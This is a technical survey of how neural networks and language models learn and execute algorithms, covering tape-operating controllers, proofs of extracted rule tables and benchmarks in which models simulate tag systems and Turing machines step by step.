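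With the tool, the model needs only its current state and the symbols it has just read at each step, so it never has to search a long text. The transformers probably did worse because their old commands and results accumulate in the text they attend to, which becomes much longer than in training. The training traces include the notes that record the state, so the models had to learn to apply the procedure but didn't have to discover it.

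### Running programs and erasing finished steps

In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to run programs in MicroPy, a small programming language that can express any computation. The model receives a program and an expression to evaluate, and writes one step at a time. Each step either looks something up, such as a variable's value, or replaces an expression with a simpler one.

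To keep the text short, Xu and colleagues use a method called PENCIL. The model marks where a smaller calculation begins and ends. When the calculation is done, separate software deletes the working and keeps only the result. For example, while evaluating (2 + 3) × 4, it would remove the steps of the addition once the model had found 5. The text therefore grows with the amount of information the program needs at one time, not with its total number of steps.

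The model had 59.5 million weights and was trained on randomly generated programs with traces of at most 128 lines. Random programs seldom produce some of the situations that can arise in a long run, so Xu and colleagues also built programs that lead to situations they chose. They then tested the model on programs written by people, including ones that copy, flip, add and multiply bit strings. It got every symbol right, even on a multiplication whose trace had 7,552 lines, about 60 times the training limit.

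The scoring was teacher-forced, which does not change the score of a model that makes no mistakes. The bit strings had only 2 to 10 digits, with one test for each length and task, and all the results come from a single training seed. The experiment therefore shows generalisation to much longer computations, but gives little evidence about long strings.

It also tests a different ability from most of the other experiments. The input includes the program for binary addition, so the model has to learn the rules of MicroPy and apply them to a program it hasn't seen before, rather than work out how to add from examples.

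## Networks that operate an external tape, and proofs of what they learned

A transformer with a scratchpad has to find the right cell in its own text, which gets harder as the text grows. Another design keeps the tape outside the network. At each step, a small controller receives only the symbol under the head and outputs a symbol to write and a direction to move. Ordinary software carries out both. The tape can grow without limit while the controller stays the same size. The controller can still fail on long inputs if its hidden state drifts, or if it has learned a rule that works only on short ones.

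### Learning from rewards and from program calls

Graves and colleagues spread the tape head over the whole memory so that backpropagation could train its moves. Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, kept whole-cell moves and trained them by reinforcement learning. Their LSTM controller had an input tape, a memory tape and an output tape. It computed a probability for each possible move and sampled one, and training raised the probability of moves that led to correct output. Backpropagation trained its choice of symbols.

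The controller learned to reverse a string, copy it several times and do a few similarly difficult tasks. Zaremba and Sutskever describe it as very difficult to train. It received a direct training signal only when it wrote an output symbol, so it got little guidance on the moves between outputs. *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples* (2015) used a similar controller that could also move over a two-dimensional input, and trained it either with rewards or by showing it the correct actions.

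Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, gave their controller much more information. The controller was an LSTM that called small programs from a fixed list, such as one that adds a column of digits and one that moves all the pointers left. The training traces recorded every call and return. Cai and colleagues changed the traces so that the addition program handled one column and then called itself on the remaining columns.

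Each call reset the LSTM's hidden state to zero, and the carry was written on the grid, so the network kept no memory of earlier columns. Its behaviour during a call depended only on the few cells it read before calling itself again, and those cells had finitely many possible contents. Testing every possibility proved that the network adds numbers of any length correctly. Cai and colleagues used this method for addition and three sorting tasks. However, their traces also specified how to divide the procedure into parts and when the network could safely discard its memory.

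### A transducer made of matrices

Papazov and colleagues use traces that hide the expert machine's states and do not divide its work into subprograms. Their main controller is the differentiable finite-state transducer. Its hidden state h is a list of d numbers, and it has three matrices of weights, A, B and C, for each tape symbol. When it reads symbol xₜ, it computes:

- the new hidden state, hₜ = A[xₜ]hₜ₋₁
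- a score for each symbol it could write, ŝₜ = B[xₜ]hₜ₋₁
- a score for each move it could make, m̂ₜ = C[xₜ]hₜ₋₁

It then writes the symbol and makes the move with the highest scores.

These matrices can hold any finite rule table. For the increment machine, let h = (1, 0) mean "carry" and h = (0, 1) mean "halted". Multiplying a matrix by (1, 0) picks out its first column, so the first columns contain the rules for the carry state:

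| Symbol read | First column of A (carry, halted) | First column of B (blank, 0, 1) | First column of C (left, stop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| blank | (0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1) |

If the controller is in the carry state and reads a 1, its new hidden state is (1, 0), the highest write score is for 0, and the highest move score is for left. It therefore writes 0, moves left and keeps carrying. If it then reads a 0, its hidden state becomes (0, 1), and it writes 1 and stops.

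Training doesn't necessarily produce such tidy weights. Any reversible change of coordinates in the hidden state gives different matrices with the same behaviour, so a person usually can't read the rules from a trained controller's weights.

The equations contain no squashing function like the one in a plain recurrent network, so the hidden state after t steps is A[xₜ]…A[x₁]h₀. A computer can multiply neighbouring pairs of these matrices in parallel, which makes training on traces faster. However, only the matrices themselves can correct small errors.

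During training, the controller receives the symbols that the expert read, and the loss compares its scores with the expert's actions. For a trace of T steps, the loss is

(1/2T) Σ (‖ŝₜ − sₜ‖² + ‖m̂ₜ − mₜ‖²),

where sₜ and mₜ have a 1 for the expert's choice and 0 for every other option. If the expert wrote 0 and the controller's scores for blank, 0 and 1 were 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the writing part of the loss for that step would be 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.14.

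The expert for addition adds the second number to the first one digit at a time. It erases the last digit of the second number, moves it left along the row below to a marker under the matching digit of the first number, and adds it there. It then passes on any carry and returns for the next digit. Each digit travels about the length of a number, so the number of steps grows with the square of the length.

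### Results and failed runs

For each arithmetic task, Papazov and colleagues trained nine controllers, varying the number of updates and how the learning rate changed. The table shows how many of the nine passed both the random and the repeated-digit tests at the longest length.

| Task | Weights | Training traces | Longest number in training | Longest number tested | Schedules that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
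| Binary addition | 891 | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 8,227 | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Binary multiplication | 5,280 | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 162,108 | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 2 of 9 |

Fewer than half of the 36 runs passed, and longer training did not reliably help. In a separate run on binary addition, the controller passed random tests up to 5,000 digits and repeated-digit tests up to 2,630 after 200,000 updates. These limits fell to 1,258 and 1,062 after 300,000 updates, then both reached 5,000 after 400,000.

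The special equations are not essential. In selected runs on the binary tasks, a plain recurrent network and a gated one reached the same limits when they operated the grid and learned from the same kind of traces. The size of the hidden state also did not have to match the expert's 11 states for binary addition. Controllers with hidden states of 8, 11, 14 or 17 numbers succeeded, and one with 5 failed.

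Decimal tasks needed more data and up to four million updates. In a second version of the controller, every column of A, B and C is a set of probabilities that add up to 1. This version learned binary arithmetic but could not fit even very small decimal training sets. Its probabilities quickly moved close to 0 or 1, where changes to the weights have almost no effect, and learning stalled.

All these tests were teacher-forced. The tests of the main controller also grouped the matrix multiplications differently from a step-by-step run, so rounding could change the result of a free run.

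Papazov and colleagues also trained a controller to run other Turing machines. The grid holds the other machine's rule table, with that machine's tape below it. The increment machine's rule for reading a 1 would become this row:

1, blank, L, 0, L, 0, 0, L

The first entry is the symbol read. The first two L's are codes for the current state and the next state, which are both "carry" here. The 0 after each is a separator. The last two entries mean "write 0" and "move left". To simulate a step, the controller finds the row that matches the simulated machine's state and symbol, works out which rows belong to the next state, and returns to the tape to write and move.

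A controller with 4,335 weights learned this from 75 traces of five machines on inputs of at most five symbols. It then ran all ten test machines correctly on 500-symbol inputs, including five that had not appeared in training, among them machines that invert, reverse and copy strings. The longest run took 15,316,822 steps. Like Xu and colleagues' transformer, this controller learned to follow a written program, so a new task required only a new table on the grid. Its designers also gave it three movable bookmarks it could jump to, so it did not have to learn to navigate between the table and the tape.

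Shorter training produced controllers that failed on one or two of the ten machines. Some controllers of the probability version ran all eight fixed-size machines but failed when the rule table was much larger than in training.

### How much the traces give away

A fair objection to these results is that the traces give away the procedure, since the network copies its expert's way of adding instead of finding its own. For simple machines, the traces leave almost nothing to discover. Papazov and Flammarion describe an algorithm that learns from such traces without a neural network. It arranges the traces in a tree, then repeatedly merges whichever two nodes shrink the tree most without creating a contradiction.

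For increments of up to five digits, the main part of this tree is a chain with one point for each 1 that the machine has changed so far. The first merger collapses the whole chain into a single carry state, which gives the correct table. The algorithm does not work for every machine, but running it on the traces for addition and multiplication would be useful for measuring how much the network's training contributes.

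The traces for addition leave more for the network to work out. While the expert carries a digit along the lower row, it reads a blank, writes a blank and moves left. These steps are the same whether the digit is 0 or 1, and the difference appears only when the expert reaches the marker and adds the digit. The trace doesn't show that the digit has to be remembered in the meantime, so the network has to learn this from errors that appear many steps later.

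The short traces also fit faulty controllers that fail on longer numbers, so the traces alone do not determine the general rule. The experiments are therefore good evidence that ordinary training on a machine's visible behaviour can teach a network what the machine has to remember, and that the resulting controller can act correctly for millions of steps, but they are not evidence that a network can invent addition.

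### Extracting a finite table

Papazov and colleagues use two methods to turn a trained controller into an ordinary rule table. The first groups similar hidden states. The controller runs freely on sample inputs while the researchers record its hidden state at every step. The procedure is then:

1. Link any two hidden states that are closer than a chosen distance, and treat each linked group as one state.
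2. If the controller took different actions in the same group on the same symbol, halve the distance and start again.
3. If the actions agree but lead to different groups, merge those groups and repeat the checks.
4. Once there are no conflicts, combine any states that behave identically.

Any pair of state and symbol that never came up in the samples stays undefined.

The second method works on the probability version. Each column of a rule table has a single 1 and 0s elsewhere, but a trained column might contain 0.9 and 0.1. The researchers train the controller for another 5,000 updates with a penalty of 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. It is 0.18 for 0.9 and 0.1, and zero for 1 and 0. The penalty's weight grows ten-billion-fold during this stage. The largest entry in each column then gives the rule.

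| Task | States in the expert | States after grouping | States after sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | 22 | 17 |
| Decimal addition | 19 | 52 | not available |
| Binary multiplication | 32 | 61 | 52 |
| Decimal multiplication | 108 | 182 | not available |
| Running other machines | 15 | 44 | 28 |

### Proving the table correct at every length

The extracted tables have more states than the experts' tables, so a direct comparison is not enough to prove them equivalent. The proofs use induction over steps. If two machines have identical tapes and heads in the same place, they read the same symbol. If they then write the same symbol and make the same move, their tapes and head positions still match. It remains to show that their states always correspond.

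The proofs divide each algorithm into phases and list which states of the extracted machine can occur in each one. In binary addition, one phase is passing on a carry. During this phase, the expert is in state 6 and the machine extracted by grouping is in state 18. If they read a 1, both write 0, move left and stay in the phase. If they read a 0 or a blank, both write 1, move down and start to return. The digits change in the same way as in the increment table. The whole proof for the extracted machine needs 27 phases and 50 such checks.

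The proof must also show that the phases cover every possible sum. Let A be the first number. After the expert has processed k digits of the second number, the place where A stood holds A plus the value of those k digits. This is true when k is zero, and each round adds the next digit with its correct place value. When no digits remain, the result is the full sum. The argument works for numbers of any length, including numbers with different lengths or leading zeros.

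All eight extracted tables have such proofs. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, wrote the proofs. The researchers checked the arguments, and a program checks the individual table entries. Two of the tables simulate other Turing machines, and they do so correctly for every machine whose symbols are 0, 1 and blank, on every nonempty binary input. On an empty input, the table obtained by grouping gets stuck because it has no rule for a blank at the first step.

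### From the table back to the network

The proofs cover the extracted tables without further assumptions. Applying them to the networks requires one assumption for each extraction method.

Grouping relies on the assumption that no further run would change the extracted graph of states and transitions. For binary addition, the graph stopped changing by the fourth of 100 runs. For decimal multiplication, it did not settle until run 1,870 of 2,000, so the evidence there is much weaker. The arithmetic runs also used numbers of at most ten digits, while the assumption covers numbers of any length.

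For sharpening, the hidden state must stay close to the one in the ideal table. Let ε be the largest total difference between them at any step, ρ the largest rounding error in a score, and μ the smallest lead that the right action has over any other in the ideal table. The network always acts correctly if

μ > ε + 2ρ.

The rounding error counts twice because it can lower the right score and raise a wrong one.

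The difficult part is showing that ε stays small forever. After sharpening, the largest probability in every column for arithmetic was within about 0.00000012 of 1. If the correct state lost that much probability at every step and never regained it, it would hold less than 40% of the total after about eight million steps. Some networks matched the expert for 50 million steps even before sharpening, so the losses evidently do not build up this way, but Papazov and colleagues have not proved that they never will.

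### Tests of finite length and searches for errors

More testing cannot settle the question in general. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can take the descriptions of any two tape controllers and compute a length such that, if the controllers produce identical traces on all inputs up to that length, they do so on all inputs. The proof uses the same kind of paired machines as Papazov and Flammarion's argument about training data.

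The difficulty comes from the tape. According to Papazov and Flammarion, if two ordinary transducers with m and n states differ, they differ on some sequence of at most m + n − 1 symbols. For the 11-state addition expert and a complete table with 22 states, this limit is 32 symbols. But a machine's own writes and moves determine what it reads from a tape, so two controllers can differ on sequences that never occur in a real run and still add every pair of numbers in exactly the same way.

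The lemma rules out a general method, but proofs about particular controllers are still possible. Papazov and colleagues relied on random tests in their 2025 experiments, citing the same kind of undecidability, but a year later they had the eight proofs.

If a model has not been proved correct, researchers can search for inputs on which it fails. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, did this for transformers whose restricted design lets software convert them into Python programs. They used a solver to find inputs on which a program might break the task's rule, and counted an error only if running the program confirmed it.

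The reversal program got 99.79% of sampled answers entirely right, but it turned 3, 1, 3 into 3, 3, 3. Lee and colleagues list this as a failure at length 5 because they count the start and end markers. The string's length was within the training range, which included strings of one to six values.

Another program had to label each value with the number of times it occurs. It scored 100% on its test sample but answered six for a string of seven 4s. It had counted to seven correctly, but seven was not among its possible answers because no training example had that answer. Only one in 46,656 random seven-value strings over six symbols consists of one repeated value. After Lee and colleagues added examples with large counts, five retrained models correctly answered all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven values. Similar changes worked much less well for sorting, where only one of about 30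 retrained models made no errors.

Converting a network to a discrete program can also introduce errors. One addition model got 90.50% of sums right before conversion, but the program extracted from its weights got 14.16% right. A proof about an extracted program therefore does not automatically apply to the network it came from.

Unlike the induction proofs, these checks cover only inputs up to a fixed length, and their running time rises quickly with length. For a more complex counting task, the solver took about 100 minutes at length seven and did not finish length eight within eight hours. Lee and colleagues instead ran the program on all 279,936 inputs of that length and found no errors.

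## Language models given a machine in the prompt

Xu and colleagues' transformer had to be trained to follow programs written in its input. A general-purpose language model can attempt this without special training. For example, a user can put the three-line increment table and the tape 1011 in the prompt and ask the model to write the tape after each step.

Most of the experiments so far test whether a network can infer a rule from examples. When the prompt contains the machine's transition table, the test instead measures whether the model can execute a rule it has been given. A mistake means the model misread the table or applied it incorrectly. The range of run lengths in the model's training data is also unknown, so a good score on 30 steps doesn't show that the model can handle longer runs than those it was trained on.

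Language models can also infer rules. In *Trace2ST* (2026), a model received recordings of industrial controllers' inputs and outputs and had to write programs that behave the same way. Its programs matched 94% of the behaviour in new recordings. An algorithm that builds a finite automaton matched 97% of the recording it learned from but only 40% of new ones. A program needs one timer instruction for a three-second delay, while the automaton needs 30 states and can't represent a delay that never occurred in its data.

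### Tag systems

The best-known test of execution is TMBench, which Wu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models*, introduced. The name stands for Turing Machine Bench, but the test uses m-tag systems, a simpler kind of machine. An m-tag system works on a queue of symbols and has a rule that assigns a string P(x) to every symbol x. At each step it reads the first symbol, adds that symbol's string to the end of the queue, and deletes the first m symbols:

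x₁x₂…xₘX → X P(x₁)

Here X is the rest of the queue. The system halts when fewer than m symbols remain. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, m is 2 and the rules are A → EDABC, B → D, C → EEEDD, D → BC and E → D. The first three steps are:

| Step | Queue before | Reads | Adds | Queue after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BAEEC | B | D | EECD |
| 2 | EECD | E | D | CDD |
| 3 | CDD | C | EEEDD | DEEEDD |

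This system halts after 18 steps, when only D is left.

Tag systems with m of at least 2 can simulate any Turing machine. Wu and colleagues prove this by treating the tape on each side of the head as a binary number and representing that number as a row of repeated pairs. Twenty cells on one side can therefore require up to about a million pairs. TMBench's short random systems test whether a model can follow simple rules accurately, and the link to Turing machines adds little to what the scores mean.

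The main test used 100 random 2-tag systems with five symbols and ran each for up to 30 steps. The models could write out every step, but the prompt told them not to use code. The table shows the average accuracy over all steps and the share of runs with no errors for some of the models, all from 2025 or earlier:

| Model | Queues correct | Whole runs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.6% | 94% |
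| Grok 3 Beta | 94.6% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.4% | 82% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.1% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.2% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.7% | 26% |
| o3-mini | 37.1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.9% | 0% |

Accuracy generally fell at later steps, though Gemini was still above 90% at step 30. Models with fewer than four billion weights struggled even with the first step. More reasoning did not always help. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, did much worse than V3, and Wu and colleagues found that some long responses merely repeated themselves.

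They also ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten systems for up to 1,000 steps. It failed on all ten, at step 16 at the earliest and after more than 680 steps at the latest. The researchers conclude that such models inevitably fail in long runs because they generate text statistically. Ten failures by one model are weak evidence that failure is inevitable, but they show how much the limit varies between systems.

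One of the reported failures involves a long repetitive queue. At step 19, the correct queue is AEEE repeated ten times, but Gemini's version is different. Transformers trained from scratch also have difficulty copying repeated symbols. Changing the symbols to numbers, Greek letters or punctuation marks had little effect on Gemini's accuracy. Accuracy was also stable when m, the number of symbols deleted per step, was between 2 and 9, but it declined at higher values and approached zero above 15.

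Wu and colleagues report that TMBench scores correlate strongly with scores on harder reasoning tests, but the correlation depends heavily on which models are included. For 12 models, the share of whole runs correct had a correlation of 0.88 with the average score on two mathematics tests and a science test. Over 35 of the models they tested, the correlation is only about 0.52. The 12 exclude o3-mini, which averaged 88.5% on the three reasoning tests but completed only 7% of its tag-system runs, and DeepSeek-V3, which did much better on tag systems than its reasoning scores would suggest.

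### Turing machines, one transition at a time

In *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines* (released November 2026), Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler used actual Turing machines. They generated 116 at random, with two, four or eight states and two symbols besides the blank. The tapes started with 8 to 64 symbols, and the machines halted after 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 transitions.

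The prompt represents the machine's state, tape contents and head position as one string, with the name of the state just before the symbol under the head. A machine that inverts bits might start with Q0 1 1 0. Its first transition changes the bit and moves the head right by replacing "Q0 1" with "0 Q0", which gives 0 Q0 1 0. For a move to the left, the replacement must also include the symbol before the state.

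In the prompt, the researchers break each transition into seven small operations, such as finding the state and looking up its rule, and ask the model to explain each one. The model then writes the new tape and waits while their software checks it. The software ends the run at the first error. A run's progress is the number of correct transitions divided by the number the machine needs to halt, so a model that makes its first mistake on transition 33 of 128 scores 32/128, or 0.25.

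The four models were DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2, all with default settings and no tools. Progress fell sharply as the machines needed more transitions, and less sharply as the tapes got longer. Every model's accuracy dropped after about 20 transitions. Gemini did best, but even its accuracy was below 25% from transition 60 onwards.

That figure is the share of runs with no errors up to that point, since each run stops at its first error. If a quarter of the runs complete 60 transitions without an error, Gemini gets about 97.7% of individual transitions right on average. The falling curve is therefore compatible with a constant, fairly small error rate.

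The ranking is not a clean comparison of the models' abilities either. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the oldest of the four, and GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.4 on long runs. The default settings probably allowed different amounts of reasoning. When every request contained only the instructions and the current tape, Gemini wrote about four times as much per unit of input as GPT-5.2. DeepSeek wrote even more than Gemini but did worse, so more text was not enough on its own.

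Lima and colleagues ran every machine twice, once with the whole conversation so far in each request and once with only the instructions and the current tape. A Turing machine needs nothing else to continue, but the models were more accurate with the full history. Only Gemini and GPT-5.2 completed any 128-transition runs, and only with the full history. Lima and colleagues suspect that the earlier explanations served as worked examples. All of those examples led to correct tapes, because each run ended at its first mistake.

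### Many states or many actions

In *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (November 2025), Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah used a machine with no tape. The prompt describes a finite-state machine with rules such as "From cat, on action red, go to desk". At every turn the model receives an action and replies with the new state. States are named with nouns and actions with adjectives, assigned at random so that the words' meanings don't help the model.

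One comparison used two machines with 80 rules each, the first with 40 states and two actions and the second with two states and 40 actions. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both did better on the machine with 40 states, even though remembering one of two states seems easier than remembering one of 40. After 50 turns, Gemini's accuracy was 100% with 40 states and about 50% with two.

Samiei and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is finding the right rule. Each state has 40 very similar rules in the two-state machine but only two in the other machine. But only two of the two-state machine's rules mention any given action, so a model that searched by action instead of by state would have just two candidates. The result may therefore depend partly on the order of the rules in the prompt. Listing the same rules by action would test this.

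The models answered these questions without reasoning first. Their performance fell sharply when a turn contained two actions instead of one, even though the machine had only four states and five actions. Performance improved greatly when the models were allowed to reason, because they could write down the intermediate state before applying the second action.

### A model's own mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (September 2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on each new step often declines during a run. It would stay constant if the model's errors were independent. They gave models a dictionary that assigned each of 100 common words a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. If the total was 12 and the next word stood for −30, the correct reply was −18.

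Models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families first did this without reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. The same models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up words or only had to add pairs of numbers. The difficulty came from doing both while keeping track of the total.

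To find out why accuracy declined, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier replies with artificial ones that contained a chosen proportion of errors. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, counting a reply as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Earlier errors therefore didn't make the calculation any harder.

Accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start even when every earlier reply was correct, so conversation length had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the earlier replies rose. Larger models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect after a correct history but still got worse after a faulty one. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They attribute it to language models learning to continue a text in the most likely way, since the likely continuation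 of a series of mistakes is another mistake.

Reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer to the earlier answers. For models that did not reason, deleting older turns helped, but asking a model to recheck its total gave mixed results and used up space in the conversation.

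Deleting history helped in this experiment because the history was a growing record of mistakes, which gave the model bad examples to follow. It hurt in Lima and colleagues' experiment, where the history contained only correct transitions.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could complete in a single response with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the large models managed no more than about six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176.

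These numbers don't translate directly into Turing machine transitions. Each step of a Turing machine determines which symbol the head reads next and which rule applies, whereas in the addition task the model has all the words in advance and can add their numbers in any order. Sinha and colleagues recognised part of this problem and repeated the test with chains of 2 × 2 matrices, whose order matters. Reasoning again greatly increased the number of steps a model could complete.

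### Long lists of instructions

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, May 2026) tested 15 openly available models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, on lists of 5 to 95 arithmetic instructions, such as "S5 = S4 ÷ S2". The list grows with the number of steps, whereas a Turing machine's table stays the same size however long the run is. The models could write out their working but had no tools.

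Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. It also fell by about 24 percentage points when instructions could use results from up to seven steps back instead of only the latest one. In some tasks, repeated multiplication could produce numbers above 10¹⁹⁰, but the size of the numbers doesn't explain the whole decline, because accuracy still fell from 59.6% to 33.6% when every value stayed below 100.

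Panda and colleagues checked each step written by the ten models that usually showed their working. The share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% on the shortest lists to 28% on the longest, although the number of correct steps before that error rose from about 4 to about 27. A constant error rate of 4% per step would give similar shares, 89% and 25%, so the decline is not evidence that the models became less accurate at individual steps.

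The kinds of error changed with length. Using the wrong value or skipping a step caused 22.5% of first errors in the shortest lists and 36.3% in the longest. Responses with no readable answer rose from 28.8% to 43.1% of all failures. Seven of the ten models reached the correct final answer in 12% to 20% of cases despite a mistake along the way, so final answers alone can overstate how faithfully a model followed the procedure.

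In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (September 2026), Pai and Xian later tested one of the same models, gpt-oss-120b, on a longer procedure. The model had to compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a 128-bit code, by making 196 tool calls in the right order. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to carry four 32-bit numbers from one round to the next and swap their places correctly. With one provider's version of the model, the code was correct in 21 of the 34 runs that produced one.

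Another 71 runs with that provider ended without a code, though some of these were development runs that the researchers had stopped. About one in five of all logged runs succeeded. In seven long runs that failed, the model jumped from round 39 straight to round 48, as if it had rounded off a block of 16.

Pai and Xian let the model's reasoning remain in the conversation between calls, and success collapsed when they removed it. Sinha and colleagues' reasoning models had managed without their earlier reasoning, but they only had to remember the running total, which was in each of their replies. In the MD5 task, the model may have used its reasoning to keep track of its place and the swapped numbers.

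### Writing a program instead

The models in these experiments all date from April 2026 or earlier, so their scores don't measure what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. Two benchmarks from October 2026 cover newer models, but on different kinds of work. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event causes the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's scores fell to about a fifth of their starting level when a scene had 13 stages. They fell much less when the model worked through the coding tool Codex CLI.

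*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tests models on long computer tasks in which they can run commands. GPT-6 Astra did best at reconstructing software, with a median of 37 steps for the tasks it solved. The benchmark's overall finding is that long tasks remain difficult even for leading models. The benchmark does not measure how many transitions of a Turing machine GPT-6 Astra could write out without running code.

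GPT-6 Astra also wrote the proofs that Papazov and colleagues' extracted tables are correct at every length. A model can do this and still make mistakes when carrying out a simple machine's steps. Each proof is much shorter than a run of millions of steps, and the model can revise a proof or a program when a check or a test reveals a mistake. In a long manual run without such checks, one wrong symbol can make everything after it wrong.

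A model with a code tool doesn't have to carry out the steps itself. These two lines of Python run any 2-tag system, given its starting queue and rules:

```
while len(queue) >= 2:
    queue = queue[2:] + rules[queue[0]]
```

The computer then applies the rule without copying errors until the system halts or the computer runs out of time or memory. A Turing machine needs only a slightly longer program. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, April 2026) compared programs with models that worked without tools. It reported results for 12 models on 115 tasks, many of which involved following an automaton or a Turing machine. The best model, o3, got 27.8% of the tasks completely right and took an average of 21 to 77 seconds, depending on the type of task. Ordinary programs took less than a thousandth of a second.

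Some of the models' errors may come from unclear tasks. An example machine in Dong and colleagues' paper has two rules for the same state and symbol. One moves right, and the other marks the symbol and moves left, but the table doesn't specify when to use each. Writing a program would not help here, because the model would still have to guess when each rule applies.

A failure after hundreds of manual steps is therefore weak evidence that a model has misunderstood the table. A better test of understanding is to ask the model for a program and run it on long tapes. Manual execution still matters for work that is hard to code, and Sinha and colleagues note that even calling the right tools requires reliable execution. In the MD5 experiment, the model had to keep its place through 196 separate calls. If it had written the whole loop as one program, the computer would have kept track of the rounds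 and the four numbers.

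## Finding out why a model failed

When a language model makes a mistake following a rule table, asking it to write the rules as a program can show whether it misread them or slipped in carrying them out. A small network that learned its rule from examples can't write such a program, so the experimenter has to infer the cause from the pattern of its errors. The table lists eight common causes, a sign each tends to leave, and a test that helps distinguish it from the others.

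| Cause | Typical sign | Separating test |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples leave the rule open | runs that fit equally well disagree on long strings | extend the training range and change nothing else |
| Unseen position values | accuracy collapses just past the longest training length | give short strings the positions of long ones |
| Shortcut | errors on unusual strings of familiar length | test short strings with rare contents |
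| Drift in a stored state | errors become more frequent as a run goes on | round or correct the state partway through |
| Ambiguous lookup | errors where stretches of the string repeat | compare strings of equal length with and without repeats |
| Too few computing steps | poor results even within the training range | add layers, rounds or a scratchpad |
| Wrong stopping | correct symbols but the wrong number of them | fix the length of the answer |
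| Independent slips | whole answers fail at a steady rate per symbol | compare error rates early and late, after correct earlier steps |

A model can fail for several of these reasons at once. The first also underlies the next two, because unseen positions and shortcuts cause failures only if the training examples are consistent with a rule that depends on them.

### Changing one thing at a time

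He and Wu traced a failure at binary addition to the training examples. Three of their systems trained on sums of up to ten symbols and got the short sums right. When they added random 100-bit numbers, they got every sum wrong, with errors in 4% to 11% of the four lowest bits and 37% to 49% of the bits beyond the twentieth. Three systems of the same design trained on sums of up to 20 symbols and got 99.2% to 100% of such sums exactly right. The design and training method were therefore adequate, but the shorter examples were not enough to determine the rule.

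He and Wu also disabled the memory lookups in the three faulty systems. Accuracy on sums of familiar length fell from 100% to between 27% and 41%, so the controllers had been using the external memory rather than simply memorising short sums, but their rule for using it worked only for short numbers.

The same kind of comparison can show whether a network has too few computing steps. He and Wu built a controller by hand that multiplies by the schoolbook method on three tapes. With about n²/2 extra steps for an input of length n (5,000 when n is 100), it got every tested product right up to length 100. Without the extra steps, it got at most 52% of the symbols right, hardly better than guessing. Their trained systems, which also had no extra steps, scored about 54%. The lack of steps is enough to explain that score, but the systems might not have learned to multiply even with more steps.

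A test for ambiguous lookup should compare strings of the same length. Zhou and colleagues' transformers copied 50-symbol strings perfectly when no symbol occurred twice but failed when the strings used only two kinds of symbol, so length alone can't explain the difference. A stricter test would use one trained model and vary only how often stretches of the string repeat.

A model that stops in the wrong place can fail even when its answer is nearly correct. One of He and Wu's adding systems got 98.9% of symbols right on long inputs, but only 70.7% of its 100-bit sums were exactly right. The errors in those sums were in the highest bits and in the marker that ends the answer. An experimenter can isolate errors in the marker by scoring the symbols before it separately, or by making the model continue until the answer has the correct length. Most of Delétang and colleagues' tasks avoid the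 problem because the network can determine the answer's length from the number of placeholders.

### The shape of the accuracy curve

Accuracy at each length is often the easiest evidence to collect about why a model failed. Suppose a model trained to reverse strings of up to 40 random bits must now reverse longer ones. The table shows the percentage of bits it would get right under each of four faults. The last two columns assume one slip per 1,000 answer steps.

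| Length | Unseen positions | Memory that repeats after 40 places | Slips that misplace every later bit | Slips that spoil one bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 100 | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| 50 | 50 | 90 | 98.7 | 99.9 |
| 80 | 50 | 75 | 98.0 | 99.9 |
| 160 | 50 | 62.5 | 96.2 | 99.9 |
| 500 | 50 | 54 | 89.3 | 99.9 |

The sudden fall in the first column resembles that of a transformer He and Wu trained, which reversed 40-bit strings without error but was at chance by length 50.

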